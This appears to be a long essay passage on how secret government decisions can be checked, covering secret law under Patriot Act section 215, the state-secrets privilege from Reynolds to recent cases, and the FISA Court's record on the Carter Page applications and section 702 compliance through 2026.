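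MacIntosh begins with Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument that there can't be a language only one person could speak competently, because there would be no difference between using it correctly and thinking one had. MacIntosh's private laws avoid this problem because several officials know them and can correct one another. An overseer that was the only one to know its rules would face a practical version of the problem, because nobody else could notice when it broke one.

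### Debating the secrecy in public

*Democratic Secrecy*, by the political theorist Dennis Thompson (1999), describes a dilemma. Citizens can't hold officials to account for a policy they don't know about, but some policies stop working once everyone knows about them. For example, police can't catch speeding drivers with unmarked cars if they publish the number plates. Thompson argues that citizens can publicly debate whether to keep that kind of secret, even if they can't debate the secret itself.

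Theorists call this second-order publicity. Pozen's example is the published presidential order that tells American officials when they may classify a document. A legislature could openly set similar rules for the overseer without anyone in the debate needing to know the chemist's method. The rules could cover which subjects the overseer may restrict, who must hear its reasons and how long a ban can last.

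This is more democratic than MacIntosh's proposal because voters agree to the secrecy. But they can only agree to what they can roughly foresee. Americans knew during the Second World War that the government would keep military secrets, but Pozen doubts that this gave them any effective notice of its radiation experiments on human subjects.

### How "relevant" came to cover everyone's phone calls

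Congress passed the Patriot Act after the September 2001 attacks. Section 215 let the FBI ask the FISA Court, which reviews surveillance requests in secret, to order the handover of "tangible things" that were "relevant to an authorized investigation". After *USA Today* reported in 2006 that phone companies were voluntarily giving the NSA records of Americans' calls, the companies began to insist on a court order. The government argued that practically all domestic call records were relevant because analysts could find terrorists' contacts only by searching the whole collection, and the court agreed and issued the order. The public could read the statute but not the court's interpretation of it.

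When Section 215 came up for renewal in 2010 and 2011, civil liberties groups campaigned to change it. They worried mostly that the FBI would find out what people borrowed from libraries, and the section became known as the "library records" provision. Manes calls the court's secret interpretation of the section a shallow secret, since everybody knew that the court might be reading the law in unexpected ways. But Pozen's definition also requires that citizens have some ability to estimate what a shallow secret contains, and even specialists guessed badly wrong, so the secret was probably deeper than Manes allows.

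Members of Congress could apparently read the interpretation by 2011, under strict controls, but few learned what it permitted. Jim Sensenbrenner, one of the Act's original sponsors, later said that he wouldn't have voted to renew section 215 if he had known. In December 2012 the Senate voted 54 to 37 against an amendment that would have made the government disclose the court's significant opinions. This was the kind of public debate that Thompson recommends, but the most alarmed senators couldn't say why they were alarmed and had to speak in vague hypotheticals, so many of their colleagues voted without knowing what was at stake.

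Snowden's leak made the interpretation public in June 2013. Technologists soon calculated that analysts could probably look through the call histories of millions of people, although the analysts had marked only a few thousand numbers as suspicious. Lawyers raised constitutional objections that the surveillance court had apparently never considered. In 2015 a federal appeals court held that the Patriot Act didn't authorise the programme. Congress narrowed the law the same year and required the government to publish the surveillance court's significant opinions.

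David Kris, a former Justice Department official whom Manes quotes, reported that intelligence officials considered the legal interpretation too closely tied to the operation to reveal safely. Manes thinks a government can usually publish what the law allows without revealing what its agencies do. That would have been difficult here, because publishing a legal interpretation that allowed the NSA to collect every phone record would have suggested that it was doing so. But newspaper reports had already given terrorists good reason in 2006 to suspect that the NSA had their phone records, so the secrecy protected less than officials claimed.

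Manes proposes judging a secret law by how much it affects the public, how far it departs from what a reader of the published law would expect, how much detail the public gets, how long the secrecy lasts and how deep it is. The secret reading of section 215 affected nearly everyone with a phone, surprised almost everybody and stayed secret for seven years. He would hardly object if the FBI had secretly decided that a law on telephone billing records covered mobile phones as well as landlines. Jenny-Brooke Condon, another legal scholar, argues that writers on secrecy pay too little attention to shallow secrets that hide illegal conduct, and the reading of section 215 supports her argument.

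### Writing reasons for a few readers

Officials who can't publish their reasons can still write them down for people who are allowed to read them. Ashley Deeks's *Secret Reason-Giving* (2020) finds that the US executive branch often does this for classified decisions. Public reasons can improve decisions, deter abuse and keep officials closer to the law. Deeks argues that secret reasons also have benefits, though these arise differently.

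In the chemist's case, the official who wants to ban her paper would have to write down which rule he is using, what her method does and why the rule applies. If he has confused her compound with a similar one, he might notice the mistake while writing, or a colleague might notice it when reading the file. A later reader could also use the file to compare how she was treated with how a better-connected laboratory was treated.

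Deeks names several audiences for secret reasons: the officials who carry out a decision, future administrations, foreign allies and a "notional public" that the writer only imagines. Officials who dislike the reasons can object, allies can refuse to help and a new administration can reverse the decision. An imagined public can do none of this and, like Manes's hypothetical public, can influence only a writer who already cares what people would think.

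Deeks claims only a "modest yet achievable" check on the executive, and the 2002 opinion on waterboarding suggests she is right to be modest. Lawyers explained their reasoning in secret and approved the technique, even though torture was a crime. But because the reasons were in writing, later officials could examine and reject them. The government stopped using torture partway through George W. Bush's presidency, and Barack Obama's administration repudiated it.

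### What the chemist can check

If the overseer publishes its rule and its interpretation of that rule, and keeps only the facts secret, the chemist can check claim 1. If the rule covers methods of making or purifying chemicals, she can see that it covers her paper. If the overseer instead bans her article about laboratory funding, she can show, without learning anything dangerous, that it has exceeded its authority. She still can't tell whether her method would help a weapon-maker.

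If the overseer hides the rule, the person bound by it can't check its authority. She also can't tell whether the rule existed before the order, because the overseer could have written it afterward. Hiding only the interpretation can do nearly as much damage, as it did with section 215 of the Patriot Act, because people then judge an official's conduct by a different reading of the law from the one he is applying.

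The overseer could also publish a rule so vague that it permits everything. Manes gives the example of a promise that surveillance will be consistent with the Fourth Amendment, the part of the US Constitution that limits searches. The public learns very little from this about what officials may do. A good test of a rule is whether a reader can describe a paper that the overseer could not forbid under it.

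| What the overseer publishes | Can the chemist check its authority? | What a weapon-maker learns |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | Nothing |
| "We may forbid anything dangerous" | Barely, since the rule excludes almost nothing | Nothing |
| "We may forbid methods of making or purifying chemicals that would substantially help someone build a weapon able to kill 1,000 people" | Yes | Very little |
| "We forbid any way of removing this impurity from this compound" | Yes | Most of the secret |

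Most overseers could publish something like the rule about weapons able to kill 1,000 people. The government in Bostrom's Szilard story would need a much broader rule, such as its ban on nuclear physics research by outsiders, because a narrow one would give the secret away. Physicists could check whether the government had stayed within the broad rule, but the rule would also stop much harmless research.

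## What does the state-secrets privilege let a court check?

Suppose the chemist sues to overturn the ban on her paper. The overseer would normally have to show the court its evidence that her method is dangerous, and her lawyers could read and challenge that evidence. In the United States, the government can avoid this by claiming the state-secrets privilege, its right to keep evidence out of a lawsuit when disclosure would endanger national security. The judge then has to decide how far to believe the claim, sometimes without reading the evidence.

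### A crash and a missing report

On 6 October 1948 a B-29 bomber took off to test secret electronic equipment. One of its engines caught fire, and the plane crashed at Waycross, Georgia, killing six of the nine crew members and three of the four civilian observers. The observers' widows sued the government and asked for the Air Force's accident report and the three surviving crew members' statements to investigators.

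The Supreme Court's *United States v. Reynolds* (1953) recounts that the government first relied on an Air Force regulation that kept accident reports inside the chain of command. The trial judge ordered it to produce the report anyway. The Secretary of the Air Force wrote to him that this would not be in the public interest, and the judge agreed to rehear the matter. The Secretary then formally claimed that the plane and its crew had been on a secret mission, which was the government's first mention of military secrets. The Air Force's top lawyer added a sworn statement that releasing the documents would seriously hamper national security, flying safety and the development of secret equipment. He offered to let the widows' lawyers question the survivors about anything that wasn't classified.

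The judge asked to read the report himself to decide whether it contained secrets. The government refused, so he treated the widows' allegations of negligence as proven and awarded them $225,000 in total. An appeals court agreed with him. His ruling let the government keep the report secret, but required it to pay damages because it did so.

The Supreme Court reversed the award in 1953 and set out the procedure that American courts still use:

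1. The head of the department that controls the information must make a formal claim of privilege, after considering the matter personally.
2. The judge decides whether there is a "reasonable danger" that producing the evidence would expose military matters that ought to stay secret.
3. The more the other side needs the evidence, the harder the judge should probe the claim.
4. Once the judge is satisfied that military secrets are at stake, the claim succeeds, however badly the other side needs the evidence.

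The Court modelled this on the right against self-incrimination. A witness who had to prove that his answer would incriminate him would have to reveal what he wanted to keep quiet. A judge therefore decides from the question and the circumstances whether an answer might be dangerous. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a witness who confesses to a judge has already suffered the harm of telling the state that may prosecute him, while an Air Force officer who shows a judge a military secret has only slightly increased the risk that an enemy will learn it.

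### Why the justices didn't read it

The justices upheld the claim by inference. Air power had proved important in the recent war, and new electronic devices were making it more effective, but those devices were useful only while they stayed secret. This plane had been testing such devices, so there was a reasonable danger that the accident report would refer to them. The Supreme Court held that when a judge can infer this much from the circumstances, he shouldn't insist on examining the document, even alone in his chambers.

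The justices also thought the widows had little need for the report, because they could have questioned the survivors but hadn't. Nothing suggested that the electronic equipment had caused the accident, so the widows should have been able to show the cause without using any secret material.

That last point also undermines the Court's decision. If the equipment had nothing to do with the crash, the Air Force could perhaps have blacked out every mention of it and released the rest. The justices asked whether the widows could find other evidence, but they didn't discuss whether the government could withhold less of the report, which is the question behind claim 3 (fit).

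The case went back to the trial court. The widows' lawyers apparently questioned the survivors, and the parties then settled for $170,000, about three-quarters of the original award.

Louis Fisher, a constitutional scholar who advised Congress for decades, argues that the Court would have done better to let the award stand or have the report examined in private, according to *In the Name of National Security*, the Federation of American Scientists' notice of his book on the case. Either option would have given the government a reason to claim the privilege carefully. Under the rule the Court chose, a department head must take personal responsibility for a statement that no outsider may ever compare with the document.

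### What the report contained

In early 2000, Judith Palya Loether, whose father had died in the Waycross crash, learned online that the Air Force had declassified its old accident records, and she ordered the file on the crash. She, one surviving widow and other relatives then asked the courts to reopen the case because they believed officials had lied under oath to hide the Air Force's negligence. They also alleged that the government had wanted a test case to establish the privilege.

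In 2003, the Supreme Court refused to reopen the case. The families then sued in Philadelphia, lost, and appealed to the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region. In *Herring v. United States* (2005), that court described the presumption against reopening a finished case as "a steep cliff-face to scale". The families had to show that an officer of the court had committed an intentional fraud, aimed at the court itself, that actually deceived it. Because they were accusing officials of lying under oath, they also had to show that the officials' statements had no truthful interpretation.

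The appeal depended on what "its" referred to in the Secretary's claim. He had said that the plane "carried confidential equipment on board" and that disclosing "its mission or information concerning its operation or performance" would be harmful. The report contained plenty of such information about the plane but hardly any about the equipment. The judges thought "its" more naturally referred to the plane, because planes have missions and equipment doesn't. The widows' own lawyers had read the sentence that way in 1952, which didn't help the families. The families lost because the claim could be interpreted as truthful.

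The families had good reason to think the secrecy claim was false. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, the declassified records mentioned "secret electronic gear" without giving details and otherwise described the negligence that caused the accident. The Air Force had already told the court that the plane was carrying secret equipment. On this view, the report would have shown the widows how to win their case while revealing almost nothing new to the Soviet Union.

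After the families lost and asked the Supreme Court to review the case, the Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* set out the government's defence. The investigators had called the mission an "electronics project" and recorded that it needed an aircraft able to drop bombs and fly at 20,000 feet or above. They had also described in detail the technical changes that the Air Force required to fix the B-29's engine trouble. The trial court in Philadelphia had found that such information could surely have compromised national security in the wrong hands. The Third Circuit added that it was nearly impossible to know which details would have interested a Soviet spy fifty years earlier.

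I̶t is possible to accept the government's reading and still think that the privilege failed in this case.

In 1953 the justices upheld the claim because they thought the report would probably refer to secret electronic equipment, but it barely did. The later defence of the claim rests largely on engine trouble, which the justices never identified as a secret. So the Secretary may have told the truth while the Court was mistaken about what it was protecting. A judge who had read the report would have noticed the mistake and known that he was deciding whether to disclose details of the engine trouble. That decision might still have been hard, because those details were both the possible secret and the widows' best evidence.

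### Removing evidence and ending the case

In *Reynolds*, the privilege removed one piece of evidence, and the widows could continue their lawsuit without it. The privilege can also end a lawsuit.

The older authority for this is *Totten v. United States* (1876). A man said that Abraham Lincoln had hired him to spy on the Confederacy, and his estate sued for his unpaid wages. The Supreme Court dismissed the case without considering any evidence, because the existence of a spying contract is a secret, and anyone who makes one implicitly agrees to keep quiet about it. This rule makes it easier for governments to hire spies, but it also lets them cheat their spies, who cannot sue.

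After the attacks of September 2001, the government used the privilege against lawsuits over CIA operations, wiretapping and torture. Four cases show how far it reaches:

- *El-Masri v. United States* (2007). Khaled El-Masri, a German citizen, said that the CIA had mistaken him for somebody else, flown him from Macedonia to Afghanistan and imprisoned him there for months. A federal appeals court dismissed his case, although newspapers had covered the story widely, because neither side could argue it without revealing how the CIA organises such operations. In 2012 the European Court of Human Rights accepted his account and ordered Macedonia to compensate him.
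- *Mohamed v. Jeppesen Dataplan* (2010). Five men sued a Boeing subsidiary that they said had planned the flights on which the CIA took them to be tortured. By six votes to five, an appeals court ended the case at the outset. Even if the men could prove their allegations from public sources, the majority thought, the company couldn't defend itself without risking secrets.
- *United States v. Zubaydah* (2022). A prisoner at Guantánamo Bay wanted two former CIA contractors to testify about his treatment at a secret prison in Poland. The Supreme Court let the government refuse to confirm that the prison had been there, though the fact was widely known, because confirmation by insiders could damage trust between intelligence services.
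- *FBI v. Fazaga* (2022). Three Muslim men in California said that the FBI had spied on them because of their religion. They argued that a surveillance law, which lets judges examine some surveillance records in private, had replaced the privilege. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, but didn't decide whether their case had to end.

El-Masri's case is the most worrying of these for anyone who wants to rely on the privilege as a form of review. The American courts dismissed it because they found that they couldn't safely hear it, and they didn't decide whether his story was true or whether the CIA had acted lawfully. The result would have been the same if he had invented the story.

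The Zubaydah decision is easier to defend than it first appears, because an official confirmation can reveal something even when everybody already believes the fact. But the Court accepted a claim about diplomatic damage even though the prison's location was no longer much of a secret. Justice Neil Gorsuch dissented, partly because he saw no point in judges pretending not to know what they knew as citizens.

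### Checks inside the government

In September 2009 Attorney General Eric Holder introduced a policy meant to catch bad claims before they reached a judge. An agency that wants to use the privilege must give the Justice Department a detailed sworn statement. A committee of senior department lawyers reviews it, and the Attorney General must personally approve the claim. The department promises to defend a claim only when disclosure could be expected to cause significant harm to national security, and never to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment. If the privilege blocks a case that credibly alleges government wrongdoing, the department is supposed to refer the allegations to an inspector general, an internal watchdog.

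These reviewers can read the secret, so they could have compared the Waycross report with the Secretary's claim, but they work for the government that wants to win the lawsuit. The policy creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a judge can't reject a claim just because officials skipped a step. The department doesn't appear to have withdrawn the policy publicly, but outsiders can't easily tell how closely officials still follow it.

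A dispute in March 2025 tested the promise about lawbreaking. The Trump administration had flown Venezuelan men to a prison in El Salvador under the Alien Enemies Act, a wartime law from 1798. Judge James Boasberg had ordered it to stop, and he asked when the planes had taken off and landed so he could tell whether officials had disobeyed him. The government claimed the privilege over those details, saying that disclosure would harm foreign relations and future operations. In April Boasberg relied on the public record to find probable cause for criminal contempt. Appeals judges later disagreed about whether he could pursue the matter.

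The flight times might have been sensitive, but they were also evidence of whether the people claiming the privilege had broken a court order. An honest official and a self-serving one would both have wanted to withhold them. Boasberg could make progress only because so much about the flights was already public.

The privilege can also defeat a company's claim. Morgan Lewis' *From Critical Materials to Bid Protests* (2026), a law firm's briefing for contractors, describes a suit in the US Court of Federal Claims in which the owner of technology for analysing geographical intelligence accused the government of infringing its patent and copyright. From 2021 the government successfully claimed the privilege over several kinds of information, including how the software worked. After about a decade of litigation, the court dismissed the case because it concluded that continuing would risk disclosure.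 Lidgett (2026) reported on 4 August that the government had escaped what appears to be the same suit. It is hard to see how the owner could have won without that information, since proving that someone copied your software usually means comparing the two programs.

### Deciding without the secret evidence

In *Reynolds* the government kept evidence from the court, whereas in the TikTok case it offered judges secret evidence that the other side's lawyers couldn't see.

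Congress passed a law banning distribution of the video app TikTok unless its Chinese parent company, ByteDance, gave up control of the American service. TikTok and some of its users argued that the law violated their freedom of speech. The Supreme Court heard the case on 10 January 2025 and unanimously upheld the law a week later (SCOTUSblog, *TikTok, Inc. v. Garland*). According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Classified Evidence in the Tiktok Case* (2025), the majority said it had relied on the public record and not on the classified evidence.

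The public record was enough because the government could describe the danger without helping anyone cause harm. The Supreme Court's opinion in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025) explains that ByteDance is subject to Chinese laws requiring it to help with intelligence work and to give the Chinese government access to its data. TikTok's lawyers could dispute the reasoning, and the judges could assess whether a milder measure would work. Justice Gorsuch, for example, considered warning users about the risks and banning the company from sending sensitive data abroad, and explained why he thought each would fail.

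In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland*, Gorsuch agreed with the result and was pleased that his colleagues had ignored the classified material. "Efforts to inject secret evidence into judicial proceedings present obvious constitutional concerns," he wrote. He pointed out that the person affected normally gets a chance to show that the evidence is untrue, and suggested that Congress might find a way to offer a similar chance when the evidence is classified. SAN's *Supreme Court justices express concern about ‘secret evidence’ in TikTok case* reports his comment at the hearing that American allies often let the opposing side's lawyers read such evidence.

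A court can follow the TikTok example whenever a general reason is both safe to publish and strong enough to justify the restriction. The chemist's overseer may not have such a reason. "Her paper would help someone make a weapon" is safe to publish, but a judge can't test that claim without knowing how the paper would help.

### What the judge tests, and who pays

Of the five claims, a judge applying *Reynolds* checks authority most thoroughly, though only the authority to withhold the evidence. He can check whether the right official formally claimed the privilege. He tests the hazard and the need for secrecy together by asking whether there is a reasonable danger that disclosure would reveal a military secret, and he may decide this from the circumstances without examining the evidence. He might check fit by looking for some part of the evidence that the government could release, but the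 justices in *Reynolds* didn't. He can't say much about even-handedness because he has no list of similar cases to compare.

The judge also may not learn whether the government did what its opponent alleges. Condon, writing mainly about requests for government documents, found that several courts had declared illegality irrelevant to whether officials may keep something secret. She proposes that a more plausible allegation of illegality should make a stronger case for disclosure. That would make it harder to hide torture or unlawful spying, but it wouldn't help when the details of an illegal act are dangerous to publish.

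In *Examining the State Secrets Privilege*, his testimony to a Senate committee, Fisher supported a bill that would have given judges clearer rules for handling state-secrets claims, but it never became law.

When the judge can't test a claim, whoever needed the evidence usually bears the loss. The widows gave up $55,000 of their award, and El-Masri received nothing from the United States. The government can also lose this way, since it may have to drop criminal charges to keep its secret. In a dispute over a cancelled military aircraft, the A-12, the government and two contractors sued each other. Federal News Network's *State secrets lawsuit leaves government, contractors unsatisfied* (2011) reports that the Supreme Court awarded money to neither side, partly because state secrets were involved.

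The trial judge in *Reynolds* had treated the government's refusal to disclose as an admission. The Supreme Court objected that Congress had never agreed to let people sue the government on those terms. There is also a practical objection. If the government lost whenever it stayed silent, anyone could sue, claiming to have been Lincoln's spy, and the government would have to pay him or reveal who its spies were.

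A legislature could shift the loss less drastically by deciding who has to go to court. If the overseer can ban the chemist's paper by issuing an order, she has to sue to overturn it, and a successful claim of privilege may end her case and leave the ban in place. If the overseer must first persuade a judge to ban the paper, as the government had to with *The Progressive*, it can't win by withholding its evidence and would have to show the judge what makes her method dangerous.

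## What does a secret court that hears one side catch?

Suppose the overseer had to persuade a judge before banning the chemist's paper, and could show him the whole file while she and her lawyer waited outside. The judge would then read the kind of evidence that the justices in *Reynolds* never looked at. The United States has had a court like this since 1978, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. It is the same FISA Court that let the NSA collect Americans' phone records, and it usually hears only the government's lawyers. Investigators have since reviewed some of its cases, so we can compare what the judges noticed with what they missed.

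### How the court works

The Chief Justice of the Supreme Court appoints the court's eleven judges, who already sit on ordinary federal courts. To tap a phone or email account inside the United States, the government has to convince one of them that there is probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent and uses, or is about to use, the phone or account. The *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the American intelligence agencies, estimates that orders based on probable cause covered 606 targets in 2025. Of these, 49 were "US persons", meaning citizens, permanent residents and some organisations.

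Section 702 of the surveillance act, which Congress added in 2008, lets agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American phone and internet companies. No judge approves the individual targets, of whom there were about 350,000 in 2025. Instead, once a year, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence submit certifications that describe the kinds of intelligence they want. They attach rules for choosing targets, protecting Americans' information and searching the messages, and the court decides whether those rules satisfy the law and the Fourth Amendment. The court also considers how well the agencies followed the previous rules, which it learns largely from the government's own reports.

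If the court refuses a request, the government can appeal to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review, which has three judges. Companies that receive orders can also object, but the targets can't because nobody tells them about the orders.

In 2015, after Snowden revealed the court's secret reading of section 215, Congress required the court to appoint an outside adviser, called an amicus, when a request raises a new or significant legal question, unless it finds that appointing one would be inappropriate. A 2024 law extended this requirement to the yearly approval of section 702. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts reports seven appointments of five people in 2024, and no case in which the judges decided against appointing one. An amicus advises the judges and doesn't represent the target, unlike the special advocates that some other countries use.

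Since 2015, the government has had to publish the court's significant opinions, but it may black out secret passages or release a summary instead. A 2024 law gave officials 180 days to do this.

### Does it approve everything?

Critics have long called the court a rubber stamp. The official figures for 2025 can support or refute that claim, depending on which ones you quote.

By the courts' own count, judges changed or refused 100 of 257 applications, or 39 per cent. They granted 157 as proposed, modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied three in full. This count starts with the proposed version that the government must send the court at least a week before it wants a decision. The U.S. Department of Justice (2026) instead gave Congress figures for final applications. It reported that the government had filed 254 for electronic surveillance or physical searches. Of these, 250 asked for electronic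 surveillance, and the court approved all 250, changing the orders in eight.

Both counts are accurate. When a government lawyer learns that a judge intends to refuse a request, the lawyer usually rewrites or drops it, so the count of final applications doesn't include the refusal.

The 39 per cent figure shows that the judges read the applications and argue about them, but it doesn't show how much bad surveillance they prevent. By the definitions of the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, a modification might shorten the surveillance or only require the government to send the court an extra report. The figure also leaves out changes the government makes to its own application, such as adding facts after a judge asks for them.

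A secret court's approval rate could not show how strict the court is. A lax court would approve nearly everything, but so would a strict one once the government's lawyers had learned what it would accept and stopped asking for anything else.

The court's individual refusals, some of them recent, are better evidence. In January 2025 the FBI asked to use a classified surveillance technique. The court appointed an amicus and then refused, because the FBI hadn't shown probable cause that a foreign power or its agent was using each of the places or accounts it wanted to monitor. When ODNI (2025) published the opinion that July, it blacked out the details of the technique but released the legal analysis.

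The next month the court refused the government's first application to use section 702 against drug trafficking. It wanted the NSA's and CIA's rules to state the stricter test that applies to information about Americans. The agencies rewrote the rules, and the court approved the new version in April. An amicus also persuaded the court to limit when the NSA may pass on Americans' names while helping to vet foreigners who want to enter the country, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA*. The article supports section 702 and suggests that those limits may go too far.

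In each of these cases, the judges found a legal flaw that a careful reader could spot in the government's papers. A false statement of fact is much harder to spot when judges have nothing to compare the papers with.

### Seventeen errors in four applications

In October 2016 the FBI obtained an order to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's presidential campaign, whom it suspected of working with the Russian government. The court renewed the order three times in 2017. A different judge signed each of the four orders.

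The Justice Department's inspector general, Michael Horowitz, later investigated how the FBI had obtained them. His staff interviewed more than 100 witnesses and compared the applications with the FBI's own files. His December 2019 report listed 17 significant errors and omissions, seven in the first application and ten in the renewals.

In one omission, the FBI presented Page's contacts with Russian intelligence officers as suspicious without telling the court that he had told another US agency about some of those contacts, or that the agency had approved him as a contact for several years. When an FBI official later asked about this, a lawyer at the bureau altered an email to say Page had not been a source. The lawyer pleaded guilty to a crime. The Justice Department eventually conceded that two of the four orders were invalid, as The Western Journal's *DOJ Reportedly Appealing Ruling*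 (2026) recounts.

Horowitz found no evidence that the agents who helped prepare the applications had deliberately misled the court, but he didn't get satisfactory explanations for the errors either. Even with the files and the witnesses, he struggled to tell mistaken officials from self-serving ones, and the judges had only the applications. Page could easily have told them about the other agency, but he didn't know there was a hearing.

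The chemist would be in the same position. If the overseer has confused her compound with a similar one, the file it shows the judge will describe the wrong compound but may still be consistent, so the judge might miss a mistake that she would see on the first page.

### An audit of 29 more

Page's case might have been unusual, since few FBI investigations are as politically charged, so Horowitz examined other applications. FBI rules require agents to keep a file containing a supporting document for every factual statement in an application. His team visited eight field offices, chose 29 applications to monitor Americans, made between 2014 and 2019, and checked each against its file.

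The FBI couldn't produce the file for four of the 29 applications. The auditors found apparent errors or unsupported statements in all 25 of the others, with an average of about 20 per application and about 65 in the worst. In his final report in 2021, Horowitz counted more than 400 failures to follow the FBI's procedures across the 29. He also reported that files were missing, destroyed or incomplete for at least 183 of the more than 7,000 applications the court had approved between 2015 and early 2020.

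Those numbers may sound worse than they are. Many of the errors were small, such as a wrong date. The Justice Department reviewed the same applications and told the court that very few of the errors were material and none would have changed the court's decision. The sample also wasn't random, so its error rate may not hold for all 7,000.

But the audit could also have missed the most serious problems, because it checked whether the FBI had a document to support everything it told the court. An agent could pass that check and still leave out a fact that helped the target, as happened with Page. To find omissions, the auditors would have had to review the whole investigation, as they did in his case.

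Congress responded to some of this in 2024. The government must now certify that an application is accurate and complete, and include anything it knows that might clear the target. The judge who issued an order against an American must generally handle every renewal of it. These rules help a judge punish an official who leaves something out, but somebody still has to discover the omission.

In the newsletter essay *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill*, Locke Step draws an encouraging lesson from the Page affair. Horowitz could count the errors because officials had sworn to a written application that he could read line by line. The FBI produces much less paperwork when it searches the messages that agencies have collected under section 702.

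### 278,000 improper searches

If a foreign target emails an American, the American's messages end up in the government's database too. FBI staff can search their part of that database for an American by name, phone number or email address. They don't need a warrant, but they need a specific reason to think the search will find foreign intelligence. Until 2024 they could also search for evidence of crimes.

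In 2018 the FISA Court ruled that the FBI wasn't keeping proper records of which searches were for Americans. The government appealed and lost the following year. According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General, the FBI changed its computer systems in 2019 so that users had to record a justification for each search for an American, and it set up an internal auditing office in 2020. But the Inspector General also says that Justice Department reviewers kept finding significant violations in 2020 and 2021 and reporting them to the court, which kept expressing serious concern.

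In an April 2022 opinion, which the government released a year later, the court recorded more than 278,000 improper searches. FBI staff had searched for people arrested during the protests over George Floyd's murder and for suspects in the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. One search covered 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The Justice Department thought only eight of the names and other identifiers had strong enough links to foreign influence to justify the search.

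The court deserves part of the credit for exposing this, because it had insisted on the records and made the government explain the violations. But Justice Department lawyers, not the judges, found the searches by checking the FBI's logs, and then told the court. The court approved section 702 for another year in the same opinion, although it could have limited or ended the FBI's access. Judges rarely carry out the threat to stop a large intelligence programme because it is so drastic, and the FBI presumably knows this.

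A federal judge in an ordinary court in Brooklyn later went further, ruling that the FBI's warrantless searches for one US resident's messages had violated the Fourth Amendment, though she let prosecutors keep the evidence. For years, the FISA Court had approved rules that allowed such searches. In the Brooklyn case, the defendant had lawyers who could argue against the government.

### Much better figures

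After the 2022 opinion, the FBI tightened its rules, and in 2024 Congress wrote many of them into law. Staff must now opt in to include section 702 data in a search. Before searching for an American, they must write down a reason and get a supervisor's or lawyer's approval. The Justice Department must audit every such search within 180 days.

The number of searches fell sharply. ODNI gives 57,094 for the year to November 2023, 5,518 for the next year and 7,413 for the year after that. Compliance seems to have improved as well, and three official sources give nearly the same rate:

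| Source | Date | Share of FBI searches for Americans that followed the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department's inspector general | October 2025 | 98.6% |
| Government fact sheet | March 2026 | 98.9% |
| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's staff | April 2026 | 98.5% |

The inspector general concluded that the widespread improper searching of a few years earlier had apparently stopped. Most of the remaining errors were slips such as typing mistakes, according to Roll Call's *Watchdog finds fewer noncompliant FBI searches under Section 702* (2025). But he based his conclusion on reports from the Justice Department and the FBI, and took the compliance rate from the Justice Department. He also found that the FBI's auditing office was understaffed, and he wouldn't say the problems were entirely over.

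The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB, in the table's last row) is a federal watchdog that examines how intelligence agencies affect people's rights, and its members can read classified material. In 2014 it said publicly that the phone-records programme lacked an adequate legal basis, more than a year before the appeals court said so. PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), which its staff issued on 2 April, was much more favourable to the government. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's summary, it found that the FBI had put all the latest rules into practice and that the rules were probably deterring unnecessary searches. The staff also worried that agents had become reluctant to run proper searches.

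By then the board had only one of its usual five members, and it needs three to make decisions. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) reports that President Trump pressed the board's three Democrats to resign in 2025, which left one Republican, Beth Williams. The staff may have done careful work, and their figure agrees with the inspector general's. But nobody from the other party was there to write a dissent, and everyone who worked on the report knew the Democrats had been pressed to resign.

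### The ruling of 17 March 2026

Sixteen days before the staff report came out, the FISA Court signed its yearly ruling on section 702. The government still hadn't published it by late November, so the public knows its contents only from press reports and what a few members of Congress have said.

The dispute is about filters. Suppose an analyst searches for a foreign target, gets 5,000 messages, and filters them for those in which a particular American took part. He ends up with the same messages as if he had searched for her, but the system may treat the filtering as sorting the results of an earlier search.

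A similar problem had come up in February 2025, when the Justice Department told the court that an FBI tool called the "participants filter" had run searches that the bureau hadn't counted properly. According to Mediafax's *Guvernul SUA ține secretă o hotărâre* (2026), a Romanian report that relies on *Wired*, the FBI switched the filter off in March 2025 and restored it after making changes that the department approved. The oversight board's staff reported that the FBI now records the tool's use as separate searches.

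The 2026 ruling went further, according to press reports summarized in IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*. *Wired* reported that filters had let analysts reach Americans' messages without the approval, written reasons and records that the law has required since 2024. The *New York Times* reported that the court treated narrowing results to one American's messages as a search for that person, and ordered the agencies to rebuild the filters. The court still approved another year of collection, until March 2027.

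Eight days after the ruling, the government published its fact sheet with the 98.9 per cent figure. *Wired* looked at seven official fact sheets from that month and found that none mentioned the court's findings. The fact sheets appeared while Congress was deciding whether to renew section 702, which was due to expire in April.

On 15 April Senator Ron Wyden, who sits on the Senate Intelligence Committee and had read the ruling, warned his colleagues that the court had found "major compliance problems". The next day Representative Thomas Massie, a Republican, wrote that he had read it and would vote against renewal. Members who had seen the ruling could act on it, but they couldn't show voters the evidence. The two leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee, one from each party, asked the government to publish the ruling by 15 May, but it didn't. The *Times* reported that the Justice Department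 had meanwhile appealed, and no result has become public.

Congress passed short extensions of Section 702 but couldn't agree on a longer one. On 11 June the House rejected another short extension by 218 votes to 198. Democrats objected to the acting Director of National Intelligence, Bill Pulte, a housing official, and some Republicans wanted a warrant requirement. Section 702 lapsed on 12 June.

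The collection continued because the law lets the agencies keep collecting until the court's approval runs out. In November the new Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, testified that the lapse hadn't substantially reduced the number of messages collected, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. He worried that companies might start to refuse orders. Congress had meant the expiry date to force a public decision about the programme, but the court's order could keep the programme running for nine months without one.

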